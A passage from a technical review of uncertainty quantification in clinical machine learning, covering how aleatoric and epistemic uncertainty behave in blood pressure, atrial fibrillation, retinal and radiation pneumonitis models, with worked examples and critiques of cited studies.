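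Different artifacts cause different kinds of uncertainty. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, reviewed 53 papers from before 2024 on ECGs, brain waves and similar signals. They class artifacts that destroy the signal, such as a disconnected electrode, as aleatoric (data noise). They class artifacts that only obscure it, such as a slowly drifting baseline or hum from the power supply, as epistemic (model ignorance), because a better model could learn to interpret the signal despite them. Heavy filtering makes the signal easier to learn from, which reduces model ignorance, but it also discards detail that no later model can recover, which adds data noise.

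Neighbouring segments from one person are also very similar, so a dataset contains less information than its size suggests. One blood pressure test set has 57,600 segments from 144 patients, or 400 each. If a model's errors on two segments from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent segments is

57,600 / (1 + 399 × 0.5) ≈ 287

An analysis that treats the segments as independent will therefore produce confidence intervals that are much too narrow for new patients.

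Finally, recordings differ in length. A model trained on ten-second segments may have to work with two-second ones, which contain only two or three heartbeats. These shorter segments are unlike the training data and carry less information, so both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should rise.

### Blood pressure on four unfamiliar datasets

Moulaeifard and colleagues tested what happens to uncertainty when a blood pressure model meets new sensors and patients. They trained a convolutional network on 416,880 ten-second PPG segments from 1,158 surgical patients in a database called VitalDB. They tested it on other patients from VitalDB and on four outside datasets:

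- **BCG:** 40 mostly healthy people in a laboratory, in five-second segments.
- **Sensors:** 1,195 intensive care patients, in five-second segments.
- **UCI:** 10,793 people from another intensive care database, in five-second segments.
- **PPGBP:** 218 people with cardiovascular disease, in 2.1-second segments.

The table gives the results for systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure numbers, in mmHg. The single network learned a noise level but had no measure of model ignorance. Its figures are medians over five training runs. The ensemble combined five networks and used the variance split. The last column is calculated from the two parts.

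| Test data | Single network: mean error | Single network: stated uncertainty | Ensemble: mean error | Ensemble: aleatoric | Ensemble: epistemic | Epistemic share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitalDB, new patients | 12.83 | 10.92 | 12.33 | 10.75 | 3.96 | 12% |
| BCG | 13.59 | 11.13 | 12.76 | 10.78 | 6.21 | 25% |
| Sensors | 18.70 | 11.67 | 18.32 | 11.84 | 8.07 | 32% |
| UCI | 19.78 | 12.20 | 19.05 | 12.40 | 8.87 | 34% |
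| PPGBP | 19.33 | 12.58 | 16.83 | 12.63 | 10.69 | 42% |

The single network's uncertainty rose only 15% under the shift from VitalDB to PPGBP, while its mean error rose 51%. If errors follow a bell curve, the mean error should be about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so an uncertainty of 12.58 on PPGBP implies a mean error of about 10 mmHg. The actual error was almost twice that. The network was already overconfident on new patients from VitalDB, where its uncertainty implied a mean error of 8.7 mmHg.

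The ensemble did better, because most of the increase was in its epistemic part, as it should be. That part was 2.7 times as large on PPGBP as on VitalDB, while the aleatoric part was only 17% larger. Some of that 17% may be correct, since a 2.1-second segment contains less information. Nobody knows the true noise level, so the study can't show how much.

Monte Carlo dropout attributed most of the added uncertainty under the same shift to noise. With 40% of units switched off, the epistemic part rose from 1.94 to 3.34 mmHg and the aleatoric part from 12.74 to 14.43 mmHg. About 14% of the increase in variance was epistemic, compared with about 69% for the ensemble. A developer who used dropout would conclude that the new recordings were noisy, when the model also had too little training data from such patients and devices.

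Even the ensemble's epistemic score did not reliably track the size of the error. On BCG the score rose by more than half, although the mean error barely changed. It was highest on PPGBP, where the ensemble made smaller errors than on Sensors or UCI. One likely reason is that the networks share a bias. The training patients had an average systolic pressure of 115 mmHg, compared with 134 for Sensors and 132 for UCI. Five networks trained on the same patients would all tend to predict too low for patients in those two datasets, and a shared error does not increase their disagreement.

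Moulaeifard and colleagues also measured how far the blood pressures in each dataset differed from those in the training data. Ranking the datasets by this difference gave nearly the same order as ranking them by error, with only Sensors and UCI swapped. But calculating the difference requires real blood pressure readings, which a cuffless device is meant to make unnecessary.

### How much of the noise is really noise?

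In this study, the aleatoric score depended on the network's random starting weights, even though it should describe the data. Across the five training runs of the single network, the noise estimates for VitalDB had a median of 10.92 mmHg and an interquartile range of 4.8 mmHg, while the mean errors had an interquartile range of only 0.43 mmHg. The runs therefore predicted blood pressure about equally well but produced considerably different estimates of how noisy the recordings were.

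A separate comparison suggests that the ensemble's noise estimate also contains a good deal of model ignorance. The comparison appears in *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026) from QUMPHY, a European measurement project on uncertainty in PPG models. It divides the VitalDB data in two ways: one tests the model on new patients, and the other on patients who have other segments in the training data. Both use ten-second recordings as input and almost the same number of training segments.

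On new patients, an ensemble of the same type of network had a mean error of 12.32 mmHg, not far below the 14.87 mmHg from predicting the median pressure for everyone. On patients who were also in the training data, the error was 8.64 mmHg. If the two sets of errors have similar distributions, the squared error was about half as large for these patients. The difference came from the training data, so much of the uncertainty about new patients was reducible, and therefore epistemic by definition. Yet in the study by Moulaeifard and colleagues, model ignorance accounted for only 12% of the ensemble's estimated variance on new VitalDB patients.

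This is probably another shared error, since none of the five networks had seen these patients. Harris and colleagues caution that the two test sets are not entirely comparable. Still, a high aleatoric score on a new wearer's pulse recording is weak evidence that blood pressure can't be predicted more accurately from it. Recordings from that wearer, paired with cuff readings, might make the predictions much more accurate.

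### What can recalibration repair?

Developers can correct overconfident uncertainty estimates after training, without changing the network. Moulaeifard and colleagues compared three such corrections, each fitted to data from 45 VitalDB patients held out of training. Temperature scaling multiplies every predicted variance by the same number. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from predicted variances to observed squared errors. Conformal prediction widens or narrows the predicted ranges until they contain the desired share of past readings.

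They judged the results by the Winkler score, which rewards narrow ranges but penalises ranges that miss. For a range that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the score is

width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value falls outside

Suppose the 95% range for a patient's pressure is 100 to 140 mmHg. If the true pressure is 130, the score is the width of the range, 40. If it is 150, the range misses by 10 mmHg, and each mmHg adds 40, so the score is 40 + 40 × 10 = 440. Lower scores are better, so very wide ranges and overconfident narrow ones both score poorly.

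The table shows the average score for the 95% range of systolic pressure, before and after conformal prediction. One ensemble learned a noise level, while the other trained on squared error, so its only measure of uncertainty was the disagreement among its networks.

| Test data | With learned noise: before | After | Squared error only: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitalDB, new patients | 89 | 76 | 329 | 96 |
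| BCG | 92 | 78 | 279 | 123 |
| Sensors | 165 | 128 | 412 | 143 |
| UCI | 173 | 136 | 444 | 156 |
| PPGBP | 131 | 110 | 126 | 576 |

Recalibration helped most where the uncertainty was far too small. The squared-error ensemble's networks disagreed by only about 3 mmHg on VitalDB, while their average prediction was off by about 12 mmHg. After conformal prediction, the ensemble's prediction ranges were usable on four of the five datasets. The ensemble with a learned noise level needed less correction. But both ensembles did much worse on Sensors and UCI than on VitalDB, because you can't tell from one source's patients how large the errors will be at another.

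On PPGBP, recalibration made the squared-error ensemble's ranges useless. Matching the networks' disagreement to their errors on VitalDB required multiplying it by about five. But on PPGBP the networks already disagreed by 25 mmHg, which was more than enough, and multiplying that by five gives a standard deviation of about 126 mmHg and a 95% range about 500 mmHg wide. Temperature scaling failed in the same way, with a score of 574, while isotonic regression scored 168. The relationship between disagreement and error had changed, but the data from the 45 calibration patients did not show this change.

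QUMPHY found that recalibration did not generally help, even on new patients from VitalDB. The ensemble's 68% ranges contained about 68% of the systolic pressures before temperature scaling and about 63% afterwards. This is compatible with the result from Moulaeifard and colleagues, because their ensemble started out overconfident, while QUMPHY's was already well calibrated and had little to gain. According to QUMPHY, the calibration and test patients may also have differed too much. The calibration set has 16,200 segments, but they come from only 45 people.

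Recalibration also can't separate the sources of uncertainty. Temperature scaling doesn't change how patients rank by uncertainty, and isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order. A patient whose uncertainty was ranked too low will therefore usually still be ranked too low.

### Why is the split harder for heart rhythm?

Blood pressure is a quantity, so its aleatoric and epistemic variances can both grow without limit. The total entropy of a yes/no outcome like AF is at most 1 bit, so when a noisy recording makes the aleatoric part high, the epistemic part has to be low. This may partly explain why the ensemble's split looked better for blood pressure than the entropy split usually does for diagnoses.

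De Jong and colleagues limit their most negative conclusion to classification, where they write that current methods cannot adequately measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately and that choosing different actions for each is therefore not yet feasible. Aleatoric uncertainty is estimated by an imperfect model, and the review acknowledges that a clinician may well correctly read an ECG for which the estimate is high. A second opinion can therefore be useful, even though under the textbook definition of aleatoric uncertainty no reader could do better.

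Modelling both data noise and model ignorance can still improve the estimate of total uncertainty. QUMPHY compared eight methods, not all of which apply to both tasks, and concluded that those covering both sources gave more reliable uncertainty estimates overall. For AF detection from 25-second wrist recordings, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 0.098 for a single network and 0.074 for an ensemble. Isotonic regression lowered the ensemble's gap to 0.050.

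That better average came with lower sensitivity to AF. After isotonic regression, the ensemble correctly classified only 46% of recordings with AF, down from 61%, although it correctly classified 95% of those without AF, up from 88%. Its AUROC hardly changed, so it ranked the recordings about as well as before, but the adjusted probabilities put more AF recordings below 50%. A screening programme that improved its calibration this way but kept the 50% threshold would miss more patients with AF.

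QUMPHY also calculated calibration separately for recordings with and without AF, and found it much worse than the average for every method. Some of this gap is unavoidable whenever a model is uncertain, so the result is less damaging than it looks. Suppose a model gives each of 100 recordings a 60% probability of AF, and 60 of them show it. The model is perfectly calibrated across all 100. But because it classifies every recording as AF, it is always right in the AF group and always wrong in the other, so its 60% confidence looks wrong in both. The test set also contains only five people without AF, too few to say much about healthy wearers.

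### Do artifacts raise the uncertainty?

Sološenko and colleagues studied how bursts of noise affect AF detection, using artifacts whose type and length they controlled. They compared a convolutional network that used the raw PPG signal with a small network that used seven measures of pulse irregularity and an index of signal quality. They trained both on wrist recordings from 34 cardiac rehabilitation patients.

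The test set contained 20,000 clean simulated signals of 25 seconds, half of them with AF, and copies of each signal with added artifacts, for a total of 260,000 signals. The artifacts lasted 4, 8 or 12 seconds and imitated a shifting device, forearm motion, hand motion or poor skin contact. A conformal method with 90% coverage marked a prediction as uncertain if it did not produce exactly one answer.

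| | Raw-signal network | Irregularity measures |
|---|---|---|
| AF detected in clean signals | 92% | 94% |
| AF detected with a 12-second device shift | 40% | 63% |
| Predictions marked uncertain, clean signals | 3% | 7% |
| Predictions marked uncertain, 12-second device shift | 6% | 34% |

The raw-signal network missed most AF after the device shift, yet marked only 6% of its predictions as uncertain. The other detector also missed many cases, but its uncertainty rose with the length of the artifact. Its quality index may have helped by giving the detector direct information about noise. Withholding uncertain predictions removed 36% to 64% of that detector's false alarms, depending on the artifact, compared with 6% to 12% for the raw-signal network.

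The comparison depends on the chosen coverage. At 95% coverage instead of 90%, the raw-signal network marked 27% of clean signals as uncertain, while the other detector marked 2%. The raw-signal network never gave a probability of AF below 0.16, so at high coverage it could not rule out AF for many healthy signals.

The conformal method can return both answers or neither. Sološenko and colleagues take "both" to mean that the signal is ambiguous, and "neither" to mean that it may be unlike the calibration data. Their score can't separate noise from unfamiliarity in this way. Each answer's score is 1 minus its probability, and the method includes an answer if its score is below a limit. If each answer has a probability of 0.5, both scores are 0.5, so a limit of 0.6 includes both answers and a limit of 0.4 includes neither, whether or not the signal is unfamiliar.

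Their own results show the same pattern. At 95% coverage, the detector with irregularity measures returned both answers for 168 of 10,000 clean signals and at least one answer for every signal. At 90% coverage, it returned neither answer for 691 signals and never returned both.

The experiment doesn't show whether added noise raises only the aleatoric score, because the researchers chose not to separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They reasoned that artifacts belong to both kinds, because artifacts behave like random noise but better sensors and processing can reduce them. The researchers also ran Monte Carlo dropout, but reported only total entropy.

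But their design would suit such a test. Every noisy signal has a clean copy, and the training recordings had not been screened for quality, so the detectors had probably seen similar artifacts. As with blurred X-rays, a familiar artifact should raise only the aleatoric score, while a type left out of training should raise the epistemic score too. The result would have to be confirmed on real recordings, since simulated artifacts leave out changes in the pulse caused by breathing, temperature or stress.

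### Measuring the size of a shift in ECGs

Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPTOOD*, built a method to measure how different a new clinic's data are before a developer retrains a model for that clinic. They first trained a network to detect AF in 8,528 short ECGs. For each new dataset, they reduced the signals to a single number that captures their main variation and measured how far the new distribution was from the old one. Their score, D, combines the Mahalanobis distance with a second distance and runs from 0 (no shift) to 1 (a very large shift).

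The score D determines how many of the network's L layers to retrain. That number is the average of (1 − D) × L and L × e^(−αD), where α sets how quickly the number falls as D rises. With ten layers and α = 1, a score of 0.2 means retraining about eight layers, and a score of 0.6 about five. It is debatable whether a higher score should mean retraining fewer layers. Doing so protects what the network has learned, but a very different dataset may need the most relearning.

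Vavaroutas and colleagues call their score "data uncertainty", a phrase that usually means aleatoric uncertainty. But the score measures the distance between two datasets, so it is distributional uncertainty in the terms used here. It does not show whether an individual ECG is noisy, and it would not detect a pure concept shift.

The method adapted well with few labels. On one collection of ECGs, with 1,000 recordings for retraining, it reached an accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 87.5% for the best alternative. On another, where the task was to distinguish adults from newborns, it reached 94.2% with 100 recordings, compared with 88.2%. It also beat the alternatives on PPG signals, even though the original network was trained only on ECGs.

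It is unclear how much the distance score contributed to these gains, because the method also tunes the training settings automatically and uses a more efficient form of retraining. Removing only the tuning lowered accuracy on the first collection from 92.2% to 88.2%. Using each distance separately also lowered accuracy, but the researchers did not compare the score with retraining a fixed number of layers while keeping everything else the same.

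### What happens when predictions repeat or look further ahead?

A monitor makes many predictions for the same person, so the share of predictions that are false alarms can differ from the share of patients who get one. Suppose an intensive care model checks every hour whether a patient looks unfamiliar, with a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary hours. If the hours were independent, 71% of ordinary patients would have at least one false alarm within a day. If every hour from one patient looked the same, only 5% would. The real share is somewhere in between, and it can't be worked out from the hourly rate alone.

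Ulmer and colleagues avoided this problem in their intensive care tests by condensing 48 hours of data into one row per stay. A model that takes the hourly data as a sequence can't avoid it, whether it uses an ensemble or a distance-aware network like the one Blattmann and colleagues tested. With such a model, the hospital has to set the limit by counting alarms per patient rather than per hour.

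Forecasts also become less certain at longer horizons, and the mix of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty changes. Suppose five networks predict a patient's score on a memory test. Random changes with a standard deviation of 2 points accumulate each year, so their variance after h years is 4h. The networks' estimates of the yearly rate of decline also differ, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The resulting differences in predicted score grow in proportion to time, so their variance is 0.25h².

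| Years ahead | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | 38% |

In this example, collecting more data would improve the ten-year forecast a lot but next year's only a little. The same applies to forecasts of slow diseases, such as those from the Alzheimer's models of Hariharan and colleagues, if the networks disagree mainly about the rate of decline. Patients also leave studies or die, so long follow-up is scarcer, which should add to model ignorance at long range.

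The epistemic share can also fall as forecasts look further ahead. Suppose the networks disagree about a patient's current resting heart rate by 4 beats per minute, but agree that any departure from the patient's usual rate halves every hour. If random variation around the usual rate has a long-run standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, the epistemic share is about 18% for a forecast one hour ahead and 1% for one three hours ahead. A single threshold for the share would therefore flag different problems at different forecast lengths, so a developer needs to set and test a threshold for each length.

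## Can a model show what its uncertainty comes from?

A high epistemic (model ignorance) score can suggest that a patient needs a specialist's opinion, but it doesn't show whether the models disagree about a blood result, a shadow on the X-ray or one rare diagnosis. Ordinary explanation methods don't show this either, because they highlight the inputs that raised or lowered the predicted risk. *Position Paper* (Fan, 2025) points out that these methods don't explain why a prediction is uncertain. Fan's example is a surgeon who wants to know whether an uncertain region comes from scarce data on some groups of patients, an imaging artifact or variation in the model.

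Researchers have tried to trace uncertainty to individual inputs, human-readable concepts, diagnoses and entire data sources. These explanations can be convincing but wrong, so the best tests introduce a known cause of uncertainty and check whether the method identifies it.

### Which inputs make a prediction noisy?

SHAP, a common explanation method, explains how one patient's prediction differs from the average prediction. It gives each input a share of that difference, equal to the input's average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) applied SHAP and similar methods to a network's predicted variance instead of its predicted value.

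Suppose a network's predicted variance for systolic blood pressure averages 60 over all patients and is 100 for one of them. SHAP might attribute +35 to poor signal quality, +10 to a high heart rate and −5 to age. If signal quality has no effect on the predicted pressure itself, an ordinary explanation of that prediction would not mention it.

Iversen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 75 inputs, of which 70 affected the average outcome and five affected only the noise. For each case, they counted how many of the five noise inputs were among the explanation's five highest-ranked inputs. The SHAP version found 85% of them when the noise followed a simple pattern and 70% when it followed a complex one. Random guessing would find 7%. An approach based on *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023), which explains a second model trained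 to predict the first one's errors, found 59% and 49%. When they added artificial noise inputs to three real tabular datasets, none of them medical, the SHAP version found 85% to 93%.

This is good evidence that the method can find a real source of noise, but its explanations were only partly correct. With the complex pattern, 44% of the total attribution went to the five inputs that drove the noise. The rest went to unrelated inputs, so a clinician looking at a bar chart would see many small false contributions.

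The method also needs enough data. In another test, Iversen and colleagues altered the three inputs that the explanation ranked as most important, which should make the predicted variance a worse guide to the actual errors. It did on a dataset of 13,750 records, but almost nothing changed on one of 1,599, and many clinical datasets are no larger than that.

A single network predicting a yes/no outcome has no separate variance to explain, and the entropy of its prediction depends only on the predicted risk. Explaining the entropy would therefore mostly mean explaining what moved the risk towards 50%.

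Even a correct explanation may not identify the cause of the noise, because it only shows what the predicted variance depends on. If a model fits older patients badly, it learns a larger variance for them, and SHAP will attribute that variance to age. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) suggests that an input with a strong effect on aleatoric uncertainty (data noise) probably interacts with something nobody measured. If the predicted noise rises sharply with smoking, for example, the developers could look for a missing measurement that matters mainly in smokers, such as lung function.

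### Which inputs do the models disagree about?

To trace epistemic uncertainty to particular inputs, a developer can explain the prediction of each network in an ensemble and compare the explanations. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes a version that scores each input by the variance of its contribution across the networks. An input that raises the predicted risk in some networks and lowers it in others gets a high score.

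Scoring inputs one at a time can mislead, because disagreements can cancel out. Suppose two networks estimate blood pressure. One adds 6 mmHg for heart rate and 1 for pulse shape, and the other adds 2 and 5. Both add 7 in total, so they agree about the patient. Yet each input's contribution has a variance of 4, and the method would report uncertainty where the ensemble has none. The missing piece is the covariance between the two contributions, which is −4:

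4 + 4 + 2 × (−4) = 0

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) shows that joint effects between inputs dominate the variance of an ensemble's predictions. Its method attributes this variance to pairs of inputs as well as single ones, and in benchmarks it was substantially more faithful than ordinary explanations. The results are harder to display, since 20 inputs form 190 pairs.

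*UbiQTree* (Dubey, Anžel and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a clinician can trust the SHAP scores themselves. Its method draws groups of trees from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, favouring the more accurate ones, and recalculates the SHAP scores for each group. It classes variation between groups as epistemic and variation among the trees within a group as aleatoric, with a third term for the overlap. Under this report's definitions, both parts are model ignorance, because the "aleatoric" part comes from randomness in how the forest grows its trees rather than from data noise in the usual sense.

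Dubey and colleagues applied it to a forest that sorted intensive care patients into short, medium and long hospital stays. The most important inputs were the numbers of transfers, clinical notes and callouts (flags that a patient may be ready to leave intensive care). These inputs also had the least stable scores. For medium stays, the correlation between an input's importance and its instability was 0.89. The direction of the effect was consistent only 46.5% of the time for callouts and 51.3% for notes. They concluded that the explanations for this group should not guide high-stakes decisions.

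That caution is reasonable, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because large contributions have more room to vary. An input that contributes 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10 varies less, relative to its size, than one that contributes 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.015. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) also found no strong correlation between the size of a contribution and its uncertainty across four explanation methods and two datasets. The intensive care analysis had no deliberately added source of uncertainty, so nobody knows whether the method identified the right inputs.

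Two explanations of uncertainty can disagree and both be correct, because they may explain different quantities. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) lists methods that divide up prediction errors, the width of a prediction range or the variance after small changes to the input. A developer has to state which quantity a chart explains.

### Which readable concept is in doubt?

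A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a person can check, then uses only those concepts to predict the answer. An X-ray model might predict "fluid around the lung" and "enlarged heart" before estimating the probability of heart failure. If the model is uncertain about the fluid but not about the heart, the radiologist knows to check the X-ray for fluid.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model for text, called CREDENCE. Five small networks predict each concept, and the variance of their predictions is the epistemic score. A separate output, trained on human annotations, gives the aleatoric score. Annotators could mark a concept as "unknown" when the text did not settle it. The two scores come from different parts of the model, so they don't limit each other as the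 two scores in the entropy split do.

The four datasets cover restaurant reviews, film reviews, emotions and hate speech, so none is medical. The best-known results come from the restaurant reviews, where the concepts were food, service, ambiance and noise. With one of the language models tested, the epistemic score correlated with wrong predictions at 0.287, and the aleatoric score correlated with the share of annotators who answered "unknown" at 0.785. An ordinary ensemble of concept models reached 0.189 and 0.356 for the same two correlations.

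The correlation of 0.287 is modest, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.68 for finding errors when 28% of predictions are wrong. The correlation of 0.785 shows that a network trained on people's answers can learn to predict which texts they find unclear. Without that training, this correlation fell to 0.356, while the epistemic correlation hardly changed. This tests the separation, but only where annotators have labelled ambiguity. On the emotion dataset, the two correlations were only 0.071 and 0.198.

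Mukherjee and colleagues also replaced uncertain concepts with their true values. Correcting the concepts with the highest aleatoric scores raised accuracy on restaurant reviews by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points for those with the highest epistemic scores. They attribute the gap to annotators disagreeing most about the concepts that matter most for the answer, while the networks' predictions differ on rare patterns that seldom affect it.

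These figures have two problems. The researchers describe correcting the five highest-scoring concepts, but the restaurant reviews have only four, so both strategies should have corrected all of them and gained the same amount. On the film reviews, they report a gain of 19.1 points although accuracy was already about 90%. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on its results.

Another difficulty in a clinic is that someone has to supply the true value. For a blurred X-ray, that usually takes another test. Clinicians can use the concept with the high aleatoric score to help choose the test, such as an ultrasound scan for fluid around the lung.

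### Which diagnoses does the disagreement concern?

Mutual information, the usual epistemic score, gives one number for all diagnoses together. Doubt between two harmless conditions can produce the same number as doubt about a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split it into one score per diagnosis:

score for diagnosis k = variance of its probability / (2 × its average probability)

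The scores add up to approximately the mutual information. Dividing by the average matters for rare diagnoses because a probability that averages 1% can't have a variance above about 0.01, however much the models disagree. Variance alone would therefore nearly always make the models seem to agree on rare diagnoses.

The table shows two invented patients, each assessed by two networks. The scores are in bits.

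| | Healthy | Mild disease | Severe disease | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient D: predictions | 70% and 50% | 25% and 45% | 5% and 5% | |
| Patient D: score | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Patient E: predictions | 60% and 60% | 39% and 31% | 1% and 9% | |
| Patient E: score | 0 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

Both patients have the same average probabilities and almost the same mutual information, but the networks disagree about severe disease only for patient E, who has the stronger case for an urgent second opinion. Patient E's scores add up to 0.026 rather than 0.030 because the formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate when a probability is small and varies a lot. Toure and Stephens provide a warning for such cases.

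The researchers tested the scores on 7,948 retinal photographs graded for diabetic damage, from a collection of 39,970. They used the rest to develop the model. Eyes with the two higher grades need treatment. The model withheld its most uncertain predictions, and the researchers measured how often it classified a remaining high-grade eye as low-grade. This error measure, averaged over all levels of withholding, was 34.7% lower when the model ranked predictions by the larger of the two high-grade scores than when it ranked them by mutual information.

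The gain was smaller at a realistic setting, where the model withheld 20% of its predictions. It missed 30.2% of the remaining high-grade eyes, compared with 33.9% using mutual information. Both rates are too high for a screening programme. The study compared ten ways of choosing which predictions to withhold, but none ranked patients only by their predicted probability of a high grade. Some of the benefit may come from focusing on the dangerous grades, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

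The best score also depended on the method used to produce several predictions. With Monte Carlo dropout, the high-grade score was hardly better than mutual information (0.419 compared with 0.425 on the overall error measure, where lower is better). A score that rises when probability moves back and forth between a low and a high grade did best, at 0.197, and was also the best with a deep ensemble.

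Toure and Stephens suggest that the scores also distinguish between kinds of mistake. When the model classified the most damaged eyes as healthy, the uncertainty was concentrated on the second-highest grade. When it placed them one grade too low, the score for "healthy" was elevated. The two mistakes had similar mutual information. Part of the difference in scores follows from the formula, which divides by the average probability and so lowers the score of whichever grade the model favours. The study also did not introduce a known cause of confusion to check the pattern against.

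A test on intensive care records did include a known shift, since its patients included newborns, who were not in the training data. The sum of the scores detected the newborns with an AUROC of 0.815, slightly above 0.802 for mutual information. The score for death alone reached only 0.740, because the shift affected the score for survival more. A hospital that monitors only the score for death could therefore miss some patients who differ from those in the training data.

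### What does another scan explain?

Radiation pneumonitis is an inflammation of the lungs that can follow radiotherapy to the chest. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from a CT scan taken before treatment and a three-dimensional map of the planned radiation dose. The study used data from 416 patients in a multi-centre trial and 213 from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. In cross-validation within each group, the AUROC was 0.86 for the trial and 0.89 for Mount Sinai.

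The model divides its uncertainty into aleatoric, epistemic and label parts. The label part covers inconsistency in how doctors grade or record pneumonitis. For 187 of the Mount Sinai patients, the researchers added a CT scan taken after treatment, which raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.95. The median aleatoric score fell by 40% to 45% and the median epistemic score by about 40%. The table shows the values for their three example patients before and after adding the scan.

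| Patient | Pneumonitis | Predicted risk | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 52% → 1% | 0.226 → 0.010 | 0.152 → 0.061 | 0.105 → 0.105 |
| 2 | Yes | 14% → 94% | 0.108 → 0.051 | 0.117 → 0.085 | 0.106 → 0.105 |
| 3 | Yes | 48% → 96% | 0.229 → 0.033 | 0.142 → 0.067 | 0.105 → 0.104 |

Adding a source and measuring the change is a sensible way to find out how much uncertainty its absence causes. But doctors took these scans within six months of treatment to diagnose pneumonitis, so some probably showed the inflammation already. Uncertainty may have fallen mostly because the scans showed existing disease rather than helped predict it. Both scores also tend to fall when the predicted risk moves away from 50%, as it did for patients 1 and 3.

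A low uncertainty score does not guarantee an accurate prediction. Patient 2's first prediction was the most wrong of the three, yet it had the lowest aleatoric and epistemic scores.

The three parts are hard to compare. The aleatoric score is a variance but the epistemic score is a standard deviation, and the model adds them. For patient 1 before the extra scan, the epistemic score is 40% of the sum. Converted to a variance, it is 0.023 (0.152²), or 9% of the new sum. The label score is almost identical for all three patients, so it can't be used to identify whose diagnosis is doubtful. With assumed error rates of 11.9% in each direction, the formula would give 0.105 for every patient.

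Yang and colleagues also ran the trial-trained model on the Mount Sinai patients, who differed from the trial patients in treatment technique and smoking habits. The AUROC was 0.83. None of the three uncertainty scores rose substantially, which the researchers take as a sign of stability. Arguably, a good epistemic score should have risen because the patients came from a different population, though the drop in performance was small enough to be chance. The model switches units off only in its final classification layers, so its epistemic score can't reflect uncertainty in how it processes the scans.

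### What do the decision curves show?

A decision curve measures whether using a model to choose patients for treatment does more good than harm. For a treatment threshold t, it plots the net benefit:

true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 20%, one correctly treated patient counts as much as four patients treated unnecessarily. Across the thresholds the researchers evaluated, the pneumonitis model had a higher net benefit in both groups of patients than treating everyone or treating no one. The net benefit rose when they excluded the quarter or third of patients with the most uncertain predictions.

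This second result doesn't show that the uncertainty scores improve decisions, because the curves cover different groups of patients. Suppose 200 of 300 patients have clear predictions, and the model leads to 40 of them being treated correctly and 10 unnecessarily. Among the 100 with uncertain predictions, 15 are treated correctly and 45 unnecessarily. At a threshold of 20%, the net benefit is 0.14 for all 300 patients and 0.19 for the 200 with clear predictions. Excluding the uncertain group raises the net benefit without changing anyone's treatment, and the excluded patients still need a decision. The researchers also chose whom to exclude by total predictive uncertainty, so the curves don't show whether separating its parts is useful.

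### When two sources disagree

When a model combines sources, they can contradict each other. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of combining the CT scan and the dose map. A product of experts multiplies the two sources' distributions, and a mixture of experts averages them.

Suppose a scan and a dose map each give an estimate of a patient's log-odds of pneumonitis, with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares the case where both estimates are 0 (a 50% risk) with the case where the scan gives +2 (88%) and the dose map gives −2 (12%).

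| | Combined estimate | Standard deviation, product | Standard deviation, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree: 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Sources conflict: +2 and −2 | 0 | 0.71 | 2.24 |

The product gives the same answer in both cases and is more certain than either source alone, even when the sources contradict each other. The mixture becomes much less certain when they conflict. In the pneumonitis model, the same operations act on internal features instead of risks, so they affect the final prediction less directly. The product had a slightly higher AUROC in both patient groups, so the more accurate method may also fail to show when the sources conflict.

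A developer can measure conflict between two sources by comparing their estimates. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the difference between them should have a standard deviation of about 1.41. A difference of 4 is 2.8 times that, which would happen by chance in about 1 patient in 200. One of the sources is then probably wrong or less precise than its stated uncertainty suggests. For example, someone may have attached the wrong patient's scan, or a previous operation may have changed the anatomy in a way the model has not learned.

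A missing source is easier to represent in this example. Without the dose map, the model uses only the scan's estimate, and the variance rises from 0.5 to 1. That increase measures how much the map would have reduced the variance, if its absence is unrelated to the patient's risk.

Evidential models can also separate conflicting evidence from lack of evidence, which Mukherjee and colleagues call dissonance and vacuity. If one source supplies 8 units of evidence for disease and another supplies 8 against it, the probability is 50%, the same as with no evidence. The evidential uncertainty score, which measures vacuity, is 0.11 in the first case and 1 in the second. A clinician who saw only that score would think the prediction in the first case was well supported, even though the sources contradict each other.

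Fan lists reliable uncertainty estimates across records, images and signals as an open challenge. The pneumonitis study did not report whether any of its scores rose when the scan and dose map disagreed. Researchers could deliberately create such a disagreement by pairing one patient's scan with another patient's dose map. A useful conflict score should rise for the mismatched pairs and stay low for the genuine ones.

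## Does acting on the separation improve care?

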